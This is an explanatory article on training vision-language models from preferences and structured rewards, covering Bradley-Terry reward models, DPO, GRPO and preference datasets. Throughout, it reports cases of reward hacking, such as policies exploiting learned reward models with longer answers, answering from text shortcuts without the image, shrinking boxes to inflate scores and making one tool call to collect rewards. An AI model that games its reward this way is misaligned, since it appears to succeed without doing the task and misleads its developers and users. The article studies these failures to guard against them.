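# Reinforcement learning from preferences and structured rewards in vision-language models: grounding, reasoning and reward hacking

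## How a vision-language model is trained from rewards

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces text. People use VLMs to read receipts, answer questions about charts, describe photographs and operate computer screens. Developers first pretrain a VLM on large collections of images and text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then train it further on rewards, which are numbers that score its responses. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

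A reward stands in for human judgement about whether a response is accurate and useful. It may come from a second model trained on human comparisons, a rule that compares the answer with a stored one, or a model that grades the reasoning. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from 2025 and 2026 preprints on a few open model families, especially Qwen-VL and InternVL.

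### What goes in and what comes out

Qwen3-VL, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a typical design, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A vision encoder turns small patches of the image into lists of numbers. A small network called the merger compresses each two-by-two block of these lists into one visual token, in the same format as the tokens (words or fragments of words) that a language model reads. The language model then writes its response one token at a time. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how, in the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors go into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. The language model was first trained on text and can continue a sentence without a picture, so further training has to teach it to use the visual tokens.

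A VLM might be shown a photograph of a kitchen counter with three mugs and asked, "How many mugs are there?" It could reply only "3", or it could first write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. The chain of thought might say, "There is a blue mug beside the sink, a white one by the kettle and another behind the toaster, so three." Visual grounding means tying such words to the right parts of the image, often by giving a box or a point. Qwen3-VL writes coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000 whatever the size of the image, so a box of [100, 400, 200, 550] around the blue mug runs from 10% to 20% of the way across and from 40% to 55% of the way down. The box is text, like the rest of the model's output, and a program can compare it with a box that a person drew.

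Reinforcement learning comes last in training and uses few questions. Qwen3-VL was pretrained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, fine-tuned on about 1.2 million example responses, and then trained by distillation from stronger models. Its reinforcement learning for reasoning used roughly 30,000 questions.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can say which of two descriptions of a photograph they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful one. A preference pair records that choice as two responses to the same input and a label marking the better one. Others copied the training method of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model. In Lambert's summary, OpenAI fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 instructions with good answers, trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and then optimised the language model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts.

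For a VLM the reward model has to take the image as well. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, build such a multimodal reward model from InternVL2-8B. They remove the part that predicts the next word and put in a layer that outputs a single number, $r(v,q,a)$, for an image $v$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$. Training follows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first answer wins. The loss is

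$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(v,q,a^{+}) - r(v,q,a^{-})\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $a^{+}$ is the preferred answer and $a^{-}$ the other one. If both get the same score, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference enters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. The strength of a preference drops out too. (Meta added a margin for it in Llama 2 and removed the margin in Llama 3, Lambert reports, because the benefit shrank with scale.)

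The VLM now becomes the policy: the model under training, seen as a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to an input $x$. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence is the average difference between a response's log-probability under the policy and under the starting model, taken over responses sampled from the policy. For a response that has become ten times as likely, the difference is about 2.3. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which leaves it less room to increase the reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of response in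 its training pairs. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", and for responses very different from those pairs, the reward model's scores are largely extrapolation.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trick is algebraic. The objective above has a known solution, in which the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Turned round, this expresses the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the input. In the Bradley-Terry loss that extra term cancels, since both responses answer the same input. What remains, in the form that Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) give in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, is a loss on the policy itself:

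$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO is much simpler to run, but in its basic form the policy learns only from pairs collected beforehand and gets no feedback on mistakes that emerge during training. Lambert thinks methods that sample new responses as training proceeds "continue to win out" despite being more demanding to run, though he admits the advantage is hard to quantify.

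### Scoring responses against their own group

InstructGPT's final step used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an algorithm that trains an extra network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. A response then counts as good only if it beats the prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic, which Wu and colleagues say roughly halves memory and compute. It samples several responses to one input, scores them all, and reinforces those above the group's average. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

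$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy answers the mug question four times, with 3, 3, 2 and 4, and a rule gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.5. Every reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. The update makes the two responses ending in 3 more likely and the other two less likely.

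If only one of the four responses is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The rarer correct responses are, the larger the advantage each one gets. If all four are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. (The formula itself would divide zero by zero in this case. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a tiny constant in its version for right-or-wrong rewards to stabilise the standard deviation.) The Qwen Team used a different algorithm, SAPO, for Qwen3-VL, but its choice of questions is consistent with this arithmetic. It sampled 16 responses per multimodal question, removed questions with no correct response, and then removed those that the model in training already passed more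 than 90% of the time.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between finely graded rewards. Four responses with scores of 0.51, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50 also get +1, +1, −1 and −1. When the scores come from a learned reward model, the 0.01 difference may be noise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists this magnification among the reasons that image generators overfit to trivial differences in score.

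The advantage then enters an objective that GRPO inherits from PPO, with the KL penalty added:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of the response under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and clipping limits how far one batch can change that ratio. Every token in a response shares the same advantage. If a chain of thought mistakes the kettle for a mug and misses the mug behind the toaster, but still arrives at 3, the tokens containing those errors also get +1.

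### From preferences to checks

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have looked for substitutes. One is an AI judge, a strong model that compares or grades responses in place of people. Another is a verifiable reward, which a fixed check computes against a known answer, for example by testing whether a number matches, a program passes its tests, or a box overlaps the reference box. Anything that checks a response and returns the reward is called a verifier, whether it is a rule, a keyword match or a judging model.

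Tülu 3, an open language model that Lambert and others released in 2024, had a small training stage of this kind, with about 10,000 prompts, after a preference stage with about a million pairs. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it the main part of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to GRPO with 16 responses per question and a KL coefficient of only 0.001. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model, against which the KL penalty is measured, with the latest policy. The reward had two terms of equal weight, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between set tags. This is about the simplest structured reward, meaning a reward built from separate terms for parts of a response. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek kept learned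 reward models out of the reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes compute.

DeepSeek still used preferences to train the finished DeepSeek-R1 on general requests, where no rule applies. The helpfulness reward came from a model trained on 66,000 preference pairs. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, labeled each pair by comparing the two responses four times in random order. DeepSeek averaged the scores, kept only pairs with a clear gap, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. Even with these precautions, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage, because it had seen that longer training could teach the policy to exploit them.

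Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-R1*, extended the same rules from text to images because many visual tasks already come with ground-truth annotations. In Qwen3-VL's training, the reasoning stage uses only tasks that rules or code can check, including grounding and visual puzzles. A general stage then combines rules with judge models, which compare each response with a reference answer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* justifies the judges on the grounds that strict matching marks valid answers wrong when their wording or format is unusual. For example, a rule that checks for the digit 3 would reject "a trio of mugs".

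### Why every reward is a proxy

Training maximises a proxy reward, which stands in for the quality its designers want. Wang and colleagues write $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ for the proxy and $r^{*}(x,y)$ for the true quality, which nobody can observe directly. Problems arise from the gap between them, $r^{*} - \tilde{r}$. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving the intended task, or while harming it. Wang and colleagues also give a stricter definition, taken from Skalse and co-authors, which requires the expected true reward to fall. The proxy and the true quality tend to rise together early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual responses on which the proxy is unreliable. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

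A preference model reduces everything its annotators cared about to one number, and the policy can learn whatever happened to correlate with approval, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. An AI judge adds errors of its own, since its labels are one model's approximation of human values. Verifiable rewards seem safer, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* credits rules with reducing reward hacking where the correct answer is unambiguous. Wang and colleagues object that a check on the final answer gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same score. Both points hold, since confident prose does not affect a rule's score, but the rule in the mug example gives a reward of 1 for "3" however the policy got there.

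Adding reward terms does not necessarily make the reward match the intended behaviour. When the Qwen Team trained models to call tools while answering image questions, one reward scored the final answer and another scored the reasoning across turns. The models increasingly made only one tool call, regardless of what the task required, and still earned both rewards. The team then added a third reward that compares the number of calls with a target for the task. Another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, estimates that target, so the third reward also relies on a proxy.

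Images make reward hacking harder to detect. A checker can redo each step of a written mathematics problem from the text alone, but the premises of an image question are in the pixels. Suppose a question asks how many mugs are in a photograph, and the response places the third mug behind a toaster that isn't there. A text-only check would miss this error because it cannot verify visual claims, and the response is otherwise coherent, with a correct sum and an answer that matches the reference.

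Giving a reward model the image helps only if the model uses it. Li and colleagues trained reward models on three vision-language preference datasets, then tested them without the images. Accuracy on new examples from the same datasets fell by an average of only 2.8 percentage points. The models had learned text-only shortcuts, which are patterns in the wording that identify the preferred response without the image. A policy can learn a similar visual shortcut, answering from language patterns while ignoring the relevant visual content. To guard against this, the Qwen Team filtered the data that prepares Qwen3-VL for long reasoning, removing every visual mathematics problem that one of its models could solve without the image. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes policies that guess from text or reason from imaginary visual details, and others that inflate a localisation score by shrinking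 a box to one pixel or stretching it over the whole image.

Some newer rewards score more than the final answer. An evidence check scores the image region or description that a response cites. A process reward model scores each step in the chain of thought, typically labeling it correct, neutral or incorrect. These rewards depend on different information and assumptions.

| Kind of reward | Information it uses | What has to be true for it to work |
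|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Image, question and whole response | Annotators looked at the image, and the score depends on it too |
| Rule | Final answer or box, and a stored reference | The reference is right, and a match means the policy did the task |
| Evidence check | The region or description a response cites, usually with its answer | The answer really rests on the cited evidence |
| Step judge | Question and reasoning steps, sometimes the image | The judge can tell a true visual claim from a fluent false one, and the written steps led to the answer |

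## Collecting preferences that depend on the image

A preference pair can teach a policy about an image only if choosing between the two responses requires looking at it. In 2023 and 2024, researchers tried four ways of making such pairs: having people compare responses, having people correct them, having models grade them, and automatically inserting errors into good answers. Most of these projects targeted hallucination, which in a VLM means describing something the image does not support. Their results come largely from LLaVA-1.5 and other old models, but newer methods still reuse the data.

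### People compare two responses

LLaVA, an early open VLM, learned to converse from about 150,000 dialogues written by a text-only version of GPT-4, which worked from captions and object boxes instead of the pictures. Some of the dialogues did not match their images. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used human feedback to correct the mismatch and called the resulting model LLaVA-RLHF.

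"Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF" collected 10,000 human comparisons at a cost of $3,000. Crowdworkers saw the image, the conversation and two responses sampled from the paper's own fine-tuned model. They chose the response with fewer hallucinations, and picked the more helpful one only if the two tied. A dull but accurate description should therefore beat an engaging one that mentions a dog that isn't in the image.

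The reward model was the weak point because it started from the same fine-tuned VLM as the policy and linked images to text just as poorly. In early experiments, it sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations. Developers of text models had dealt with reward hacking by repeatedly collecting new comparisons, but Sun and colleagues thought this too costly and saw no guarantee that it would make the reward model better at judging images.

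Fact-RLHF gave the reward model text to check responses against. For photographs from COCO, a widely used image collection, the reward model also received five human-written captions. For questions from A-OKVQA, a question-answering dataset, it received three written rationales. It had this information both while learning from the comparisons and while scoring the policy, which saw only the image and the question. If the policy described a dog that wasn't in the photograph, the absence of a dog from all five captions counted against the response. Fact-RLHF also penalised wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions. It penalised length too, because reinforcement learning had made the responses longer, and longer ones tended to contain more hallucinations.

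Ordinary RLHF raised the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score on LLaVA-Bench from 86.3 to 93.4, but left its score on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test, at 1.8. Fact-RLHF raised the two scores to 94.1 and 2.1. (GPT-4V, a commercial VLM from OpenAI, later scored 3.49 on MMHal-Bench.) Sun and colleagues attribute the flat hallucination score to the policy exploiting the plain reward model with longer answers. Because Fact-RLHF added the captions and the two penalties together, the comparison doesn't show how much the captions contributed. Captions also help only with details their writers mentioned, and five captions of a kitchen may all omit the mug behind the toaster.

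MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, which Sun and colleagues chose because an earlier LLaVA model hallucinated on them. A text-only GPT-4 grades each response against a human-written answer and a list of objects in the image. It agreed with people in 94% of cases when judging two models' responses, but Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

### People correct the mistakes

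A ranking says little about why one response is better. One long description may misread a clock while another miscounts the people, and even a clear winner doesn't reveal the right time. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected response into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

Here $Y_p$ is the behaviour that people actually prefer, such as being accurate. $Y_s$ is a shallow pattern that happens to correlate with the label, such as particular words appearing more often in preferred responses, and it leads to reward hacking. $Y_n$ is ordinary variation in phrasing, which slows learning.

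RLHF-V tries to isolate $Y_p$. Annotators read responses from Muffin, a VLM, to 1,400 prompts and corrected only the wrong segments. Each original became the rejected response and its corrected version the preferred one. The annotated responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41.2% involved objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers.

Since most of the text is the same in both versions, Yu, Yao and colleagues also changed DPO so that the corrected tokens count for more. Their variant scores a response as

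$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$$

where $y_u$ are the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ the corrected ones, and $\gamma = 5$. In an 80-token response with 8 corrected tokens, those 8 would normally carry 10% of the weight. With $\gamma = 5$ they carry 40/112, or about 36%.

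On MHumanEval, a set of 146 prompts whose responses people check by hand, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. About half of this drop came before training on the corrections, when Yu, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a human-labeled question-answering dataset, which lowered the rate to 65.1%. Training on the corrections with ordinary DPO lowered it to 57.5%, so the special weighting accounts for the remaining two percentage points, or about three responses.

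The evidence for corrections over rankings is stronger. When trained on 200 corrected examples, the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on ten times as many comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF.

### Models supply the labels

The cost of human annotation kept both datasets small, at 10,000 and 1,400 examples, and mostly limited them to hallucination. In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) replaced the annotators with GPT-4V. They collected 82,400 instructions covering 67,000 images and had at least four models from a pool of 12 respond to each. GPT-4V received the image and rated the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations. The ratings produced 399,400 preference pairs. At the reported $0.004 per instruction, the labels would have cost about $330.

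In a sample of 200 comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, the same rate at which people agreed with each other. That makes it a reasonable substitute for an annotator, though not a dependable check on what is in the image. Li, Xie and colleagues attribute some of its wrong labels to misreading the image. They also found that its faithfulness ratings closely followed its helpfulness ratings, and suspect that it rates a response as more accurate when the response sounds helpful.

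Averaging the three ratings adds to the problem. A response rated 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33, so it ranks above one rated 3, 4 and 5, which averages 4.0. Training on this pair would teach the policy to prefer the less faithful response.

Training Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO on VLFeedback produced Silkie. The training raised the model's MMHal-Bench score modestly, from 2.89 to 3.02, and its perception score on MME, a general test of VLMs, from 1439.1 to 1539.6. Li, Xie and colleagues also trained a version without the ratings, always treating GPT-4V's response as the preferred one. That version's perception score fell to 1210.0, partly because it copied GPT-4V's detailed style when answering questions that required a set format.

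In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to remove differences in style between the responses being compared. They sample several responses from one model, changing only the random seed. A language model then splits each response into factual claims and turns each claim into a yes/no question, such as "Is there a blue mug beside the sink?" An open VLM answers each question from the image. The response's score is minus the number of claims for which the VLM rates "no" as more likely than "yes", so a description with one invented object scores −1 and ranks below a description with none.

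This score favours short responses because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. To offset this bias, Yu, Zhang and colleagues drop pairs with very short preferred responses until the average difference in length is under one word. They train with DPO on up to two pairs per instruction, then sample and label new responses from the updated model. They repeat this for four rounds, using 4,000 instructions in each.

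The share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's image descriptions that mentioned a nonexistent common object fell from 54.5% to 10.5% on Object HalBench, a test based on COCO's object labels. On the broader MHumanEval the rate fell less, from 67.1% to 44.5%. Breaking responses into claims mattered a great deal. When people checked the pairs, they accepted 96.7% of the labels, against 66.7% when the same VLM graded whole responses. (Ties counted as acceptance, so these figures aren't comparable with VLFeedback's 76%.)

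More accurate preferred responses can make worse training data. In one ablation using RLHF-V's prompts, Yu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's preferred responses with versions that people had corrected. The human versions were more accurate, but training on them led to a hallucination rate of 25.7% on Object HalBench, compared with 10.1% for the model's responses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the human text introduced shallow patterns, the $Y_s$ of RLHF-V. The human versions were also further from anything LLaVA would write itself, which may have contributed.

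### Errors inserted on purpose

Yiyang Zhou and others released POVID, a dataset of 17,200 examples, in 2024. In each example, the preferred response is a standard answer and the rejected response is the same answer with hallucinations inserted. No judge has to compare the two, because the label is correct as long as the standard answer is correct and the inserted details are false.

Three papers report MMHal-Bench scores for LLaVA-1.5 7B before and after POVID training. The score rose from 2.42 to 2.69 in VLFeedback, from 1.86 to 2.08 in RLAIF-V, and from 2.01 to 2.26 in *Groc-PO* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The gains are similar, between 0.22 and 0.27, but the starting scores differ by as much as 0.56. It is therefore unsafe to compare scores from different papers, even for the same model and test. In VLFeedback's tests, POVID training also lowered LLaVA's perception score on MME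 from 1510.7 to 1423.9.

POVID's labels are reliable, but its method of generating rejected responses can leave clues in the text that they are the rejected ones. The other datasets may contain their own clues.

| Dataset | Where the two responses come from | What the wording could give away |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | The same fine-tuned model | Length or tone, if annotators favour one |
| RLHF-V | A model's text and a person's correction of it | Human phrasing in the corrected segments |
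| VLFeedback | Usually different models from a pool of 12 | The style of the stronger model |
| RLAIF-V | One model with different random seeds | Fewer or vaguer claims |
| POVID | A standard answer and an altered copy | Phrases added along with the error |

### How DPO can learn without looking

Suppose a photograph shows a kettle and a blue mug beside a sink. The preferred caption is "A kettle and a blue mug stand beside the sink", and the rejected caption has "bowl" in place of "mug". It is impossible to tell which caption is true without the photograph. A second photograph shows a blue bowl in place of the mug, so the preference labels are reversed.

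Let $\Delta$ be the lead that DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, gives the mug caption over the bowl caption. A policy that ignores the image has the same $\Delta$ for both photographs, so its average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log(1+e^{-\Delta}) + \log(1+e^{\Delta})\right]$$

This equals 0.69 when $\Delta = 0$ and is higher for every other fixed value, such as 1.13 at $\Delta = 2$. It can fall below 0.69 only if $\Delta$ depends on the picture.

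The second photograph is essential because, in a dataset where kitchen counters hold mugs far more often than bowls, a policy could lower its loss by always choosing the mug. VLMs already show this kind of bias. Yu, Yao and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated the ten objects most common in living rooms at a rate of 25.2% across all images, but 41.8% in images of living rooms.

Now suppose that the method for inserting errors also ends every rejected caption with "lending the room a cosy feel". The policy can learn to avoid that ending whatever the picture shows. With $\beta = 0.1$, lowering the ending's log-probability by 20 relative to the starting model puts the preferred caption ahead by 2 for both photographs, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. The training curve suggests that the policy has improved, but it is no better at telling a mug from a bowl.

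POVID's preference pairs contain a real example of this flourish. Li and colleagues found in *The Devil Is in the Details* that POVID's inserted errors often come with descriptive details that the question didn't ask for, and their reward model could pick the preferred response 98.8% of the time without the image. DPO trains on the same pairs with the same kind of loss, so the policy can learn this shortcut directly.

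### Changing the image instead of the text

mDPO, which Fei Wang, Wenxuan Zhou and others introduced in 2024, adds a comparison in which the response stays the same and the image changes. For a question $q$, the true image $m$ and a corrupted copy $\tilde{m}$, such as a small crop of the original, the added loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid m,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid \tilde{m},q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid \tilde{m},q)}\right)$$

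Both sides of the comparison use the same preferred response $y^{+}$, so any preference for its wording cancels out. If training makes the mug caption more likely by the same factor under both images, the difference is zero and the loss stays at 0.69. The loss falls only when the caption's probability increases by a larger factor under the true image than under the corrupted one. mDPO also keeps the ordinary DPO comparison and adds a term that discourages the preferred response from becoming less likely than it was at the start. DPO alone doesn't prevent this, because its loss still falls if the rejected response's probability drops further.

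Zheng, Liu and colleagues list hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench for LLaVA-1.5 7B of 58.3% with ordinary DPO and 54.0% with mDPO, a difference of about four questions.

The corrupted image makes the policy use the picture, but not necessarily the relevant part. A policy could lower this loss by recognising that an image is damaged and making every detailed caption less likely. A photograph with a bowl in place of the mug would be a stricter test, but finding such matched photographs is much harder than making crops.

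PerPO (Perceptual Preference Optimization, 2025) calls the problem "image-unconditional reward hacking" and addresses it by ranking responses on tasks with a known visual answer, such as drawing a box around an object. The policy produces several candidates, and each is scored by how far it is from the correct answer. Training then uses the whole ranking, with a larger margin where the scores differ more. Candidate boxes for the same mug are all sets of four numbers, so style is almost no help in telling which is best. The method needs a correct answer to measure against, which an open-ended description of a kitchen doesn't have.

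### Preferences for each stage of an answer

MM-RLHF (2025) later built a preference dataset and a new reward model. Groc-PO (July 2026) collects preferences on the steps before the final answer. Zheng and colleagues argue that many wrong answers start with a mistake about what is in the image, and that a preference between final answers gives only an indirect signal about that mistake.

Their dataset has three linked questions for each of 5,733 images, or 17,199 preference pairs. The images come from a larger release of RLHF-V than the original 1,400 examples. For the first question, the policy lists the objects in the image and their main attributes. GPT-4o writes and checks the preferred list, and rule-based edits add errors to make the rejected one. The second question and its human corrections come from RLHF-V. For the third, GPT-4o writes a harder reasoning question and the preferred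 answer, and LLaVA, the model being trained, generates the rejected answer. Each prompt includes the preferred answers to earlier questions. Three PhD students audited about 12% of the preferred responses.

Groc-PO multiplies each pair's DPO loss by two weights:

$$w = \big(1 + \alpha(s-1)\big)\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)^{\eta}$$

where $s$ is the stage and $\Delta$ is again the preferred response's lead. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the three stages get weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.5. With $\eta = 2$, the second weight is 0.25 for a pair that the policy can't yet separate, and about 0.014 once the preferred response leads by 2. Pairs that the policy can already tell apart soon stop mattering. That should limit the effect of an obvious stylistic giveaway, though only after the policy has learned it.

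On MMHal-Bench, LLaVA-1.5 7B's hallucination rate fell from 61.4% to 47.0%. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 40% to 32%, against 38% with ordinary DPO.

The ablations support the weights more than the stages. Training on the same pairs without the earlier answers in the prompt gave a rate of 61.0%, and restoring those answers with the ordinary DPO loss gave 60.0%. Adding both weights lowered the rate to 47.0%, but this depended on $\alpha$, with rates of 57.0% at $\alpha = 0$ and 55.5% at $\alpha = 0.5$. The test has only 96 questions, so such a narrow optimum may be partly due to chance.

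Groc-PO's pairs also reintroduce some of the earlier cues that can reveal the preferred answer without the image. In the third stage, GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer and LLaVA wrote the rejected one, so a difference in style could identify the label. The prompt contains a correct object list and a corrected description, so the policy may be able to answer without the picture. No published ablation trains on the same pairs with the images removed, a test that would show how much of the improvement depends on seeing them.

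*From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) also trains a VLM in stages, but without preference pairs. It uses GRPO in three stages, with a reward that adds an accuracy term to a format term. Because there are no rejected responses, the policy cannot learn to recognise their style, but it can still earn the accuracy reward by guessing the answer from the question.

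## Training a multimodal reward model

DPO learns directly from preference pairs, but GRPO and PPO need a score for every new response that the policy writes during training. A multimodal reward model can supply this score when no rule can. Developers start from a VLM, which can already read the image and the question, and train it to reproduce the choices in a preference dataset. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares three designs. The first gives only a number, the second writes a critique and then gives a number, and the third picks the better of two responses. ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL uses the third design, while Xiaomi's MiMo-VL has one reward model for text questions and another for questions with images.

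### Three ways to turn a response into a reward

Suppose the policy answers the question about the three mugs twice. One response finds all three, and the other misses the mug behind the toaster.

A scalar reward model takes the image, the question and one response as input. A small network called the reward head converts the VLM's internal state after the last token into a number, such as 2.1 for one response and −0.4 for another. In the critique design, the model first generates a critique, such as "This response overlooks the mug behind the toaster", and the head scores that text.

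A generative reward model has no head. It takes both responses together, usually writes out some reasoning, and ends with a verdict of 1 or 2. In the simplest version, training maximises the probability of the right verdict:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\phi(w = l \mid v, q, a_1, a_2)\right]$$

Here $w$ is the verdict and $l$ is the label from the preference dataset.

The designs differ greatly in how much compute they need. With GRPO and eight responses per question, a scalar model processes eight responses without generating any text, while a critique model generates eight critiques. A generative model compares 28 pairs, or makes 56 comparisons if it is given each pair in both orders to help cancel any bias towards the response shown first. Each comparison may involve a long chain of thought, generated one token at a time.

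The extra work of generating a critique makes the judgement readable. If the reward model writes that there is no mug behind the toaster when there is one, a person can see that it misread the photograph, which a score of −0.4 alone would not show. The critique is still only a partial explanation, because training doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons produced the score.

All the designs assume that the reward model interprets the image at least as accurately as the policy does. Otherwise it will penalise the policy for correctly counting a mug that the reward model failed to detect. They also assume that preferences learned from old responses still apply to new ones as training changes the policy. Finally, they combine fluency and visual accuracy into one score, and there may be no single correct weighting. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that human preferences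 cluster around several points instead of one, and notes that even generative reward models usually reduce them to a single score.

### A scalar model: Skywork-VL Reward

For *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) put most of their effort into the data. They started with three public datasets: 113,000 examples graded by GPT-4o, the 83,000 pairs of RLAIF-V, and 80,000 text-only pairs. After removing duplicates and doubtful judgements, they had about 200,000 pairs, which they used to train a temporary reward model. They then used its scores to find pairs in which the preferred response scored poorly or only slightly higher than the rejected one. GPT-4o wrote a new preferred response for each of those pairs.

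That refinement left 150,000 pairs. The team added comparisons from an in-house set of about 50,000, in which annotators judged solutions to mathematics and science problems. For just over half of these solutions, one model described the image and DeepSeek-R1 then reasoned from the description alone. The final dataset has about 190,000 comparisons, roughly 70% of them with images.

GPT-4o's rewriting makes the pairs easier to separate, but the reward model could learn to recognise the stronger model's style, a risk shared by VLFeedback and the third stage of Groc-PO.

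The reward model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward head. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss, first on pairs with images and then with text-only pairs added. They froze the vision encoder, so training could change how the model uses visual information but could not make the encoder capture details it had missed.

On VL-RewardBench, a test with 1,250 examples, Skywork-VL Reward picked the preferred response 73.1% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B prompted to act as a judge. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 80.0% on hallucination and from 43.4% to 66.0% on general questions. On reasoning, the third part of the test, it fell from 63.0% to 61.0%, even though the training data included annotated science and mathematics problems.

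The paper's examples suggest that style has a large effect on the score. In one example, two responses both correctly find the area of a sector of a circle, but the tidier one scores 5.86 and the other, which repeatedly breaks off with "wait", scores −15.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means odds of about two billion to one in favour of the tidier response. Wang, Wang and colleagues present the gap as sensitivity to the quality of reasoning. However, a penalty that large for rambling could also make a concise response with a visual mistake score higher than a rambling response without one.

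### A critique before the score: MM-RLHF

MM-RLHF's reward model needs critiques to imitate as well as preference pairs. People wrote the critiques for the original model, an approach that Zhang, Yang and colleagues consider hard to scale. The written critique can also introduce errors. If it contains the false claim that the third mug doesn't exist, the head scores the response using a false description of the photograph.

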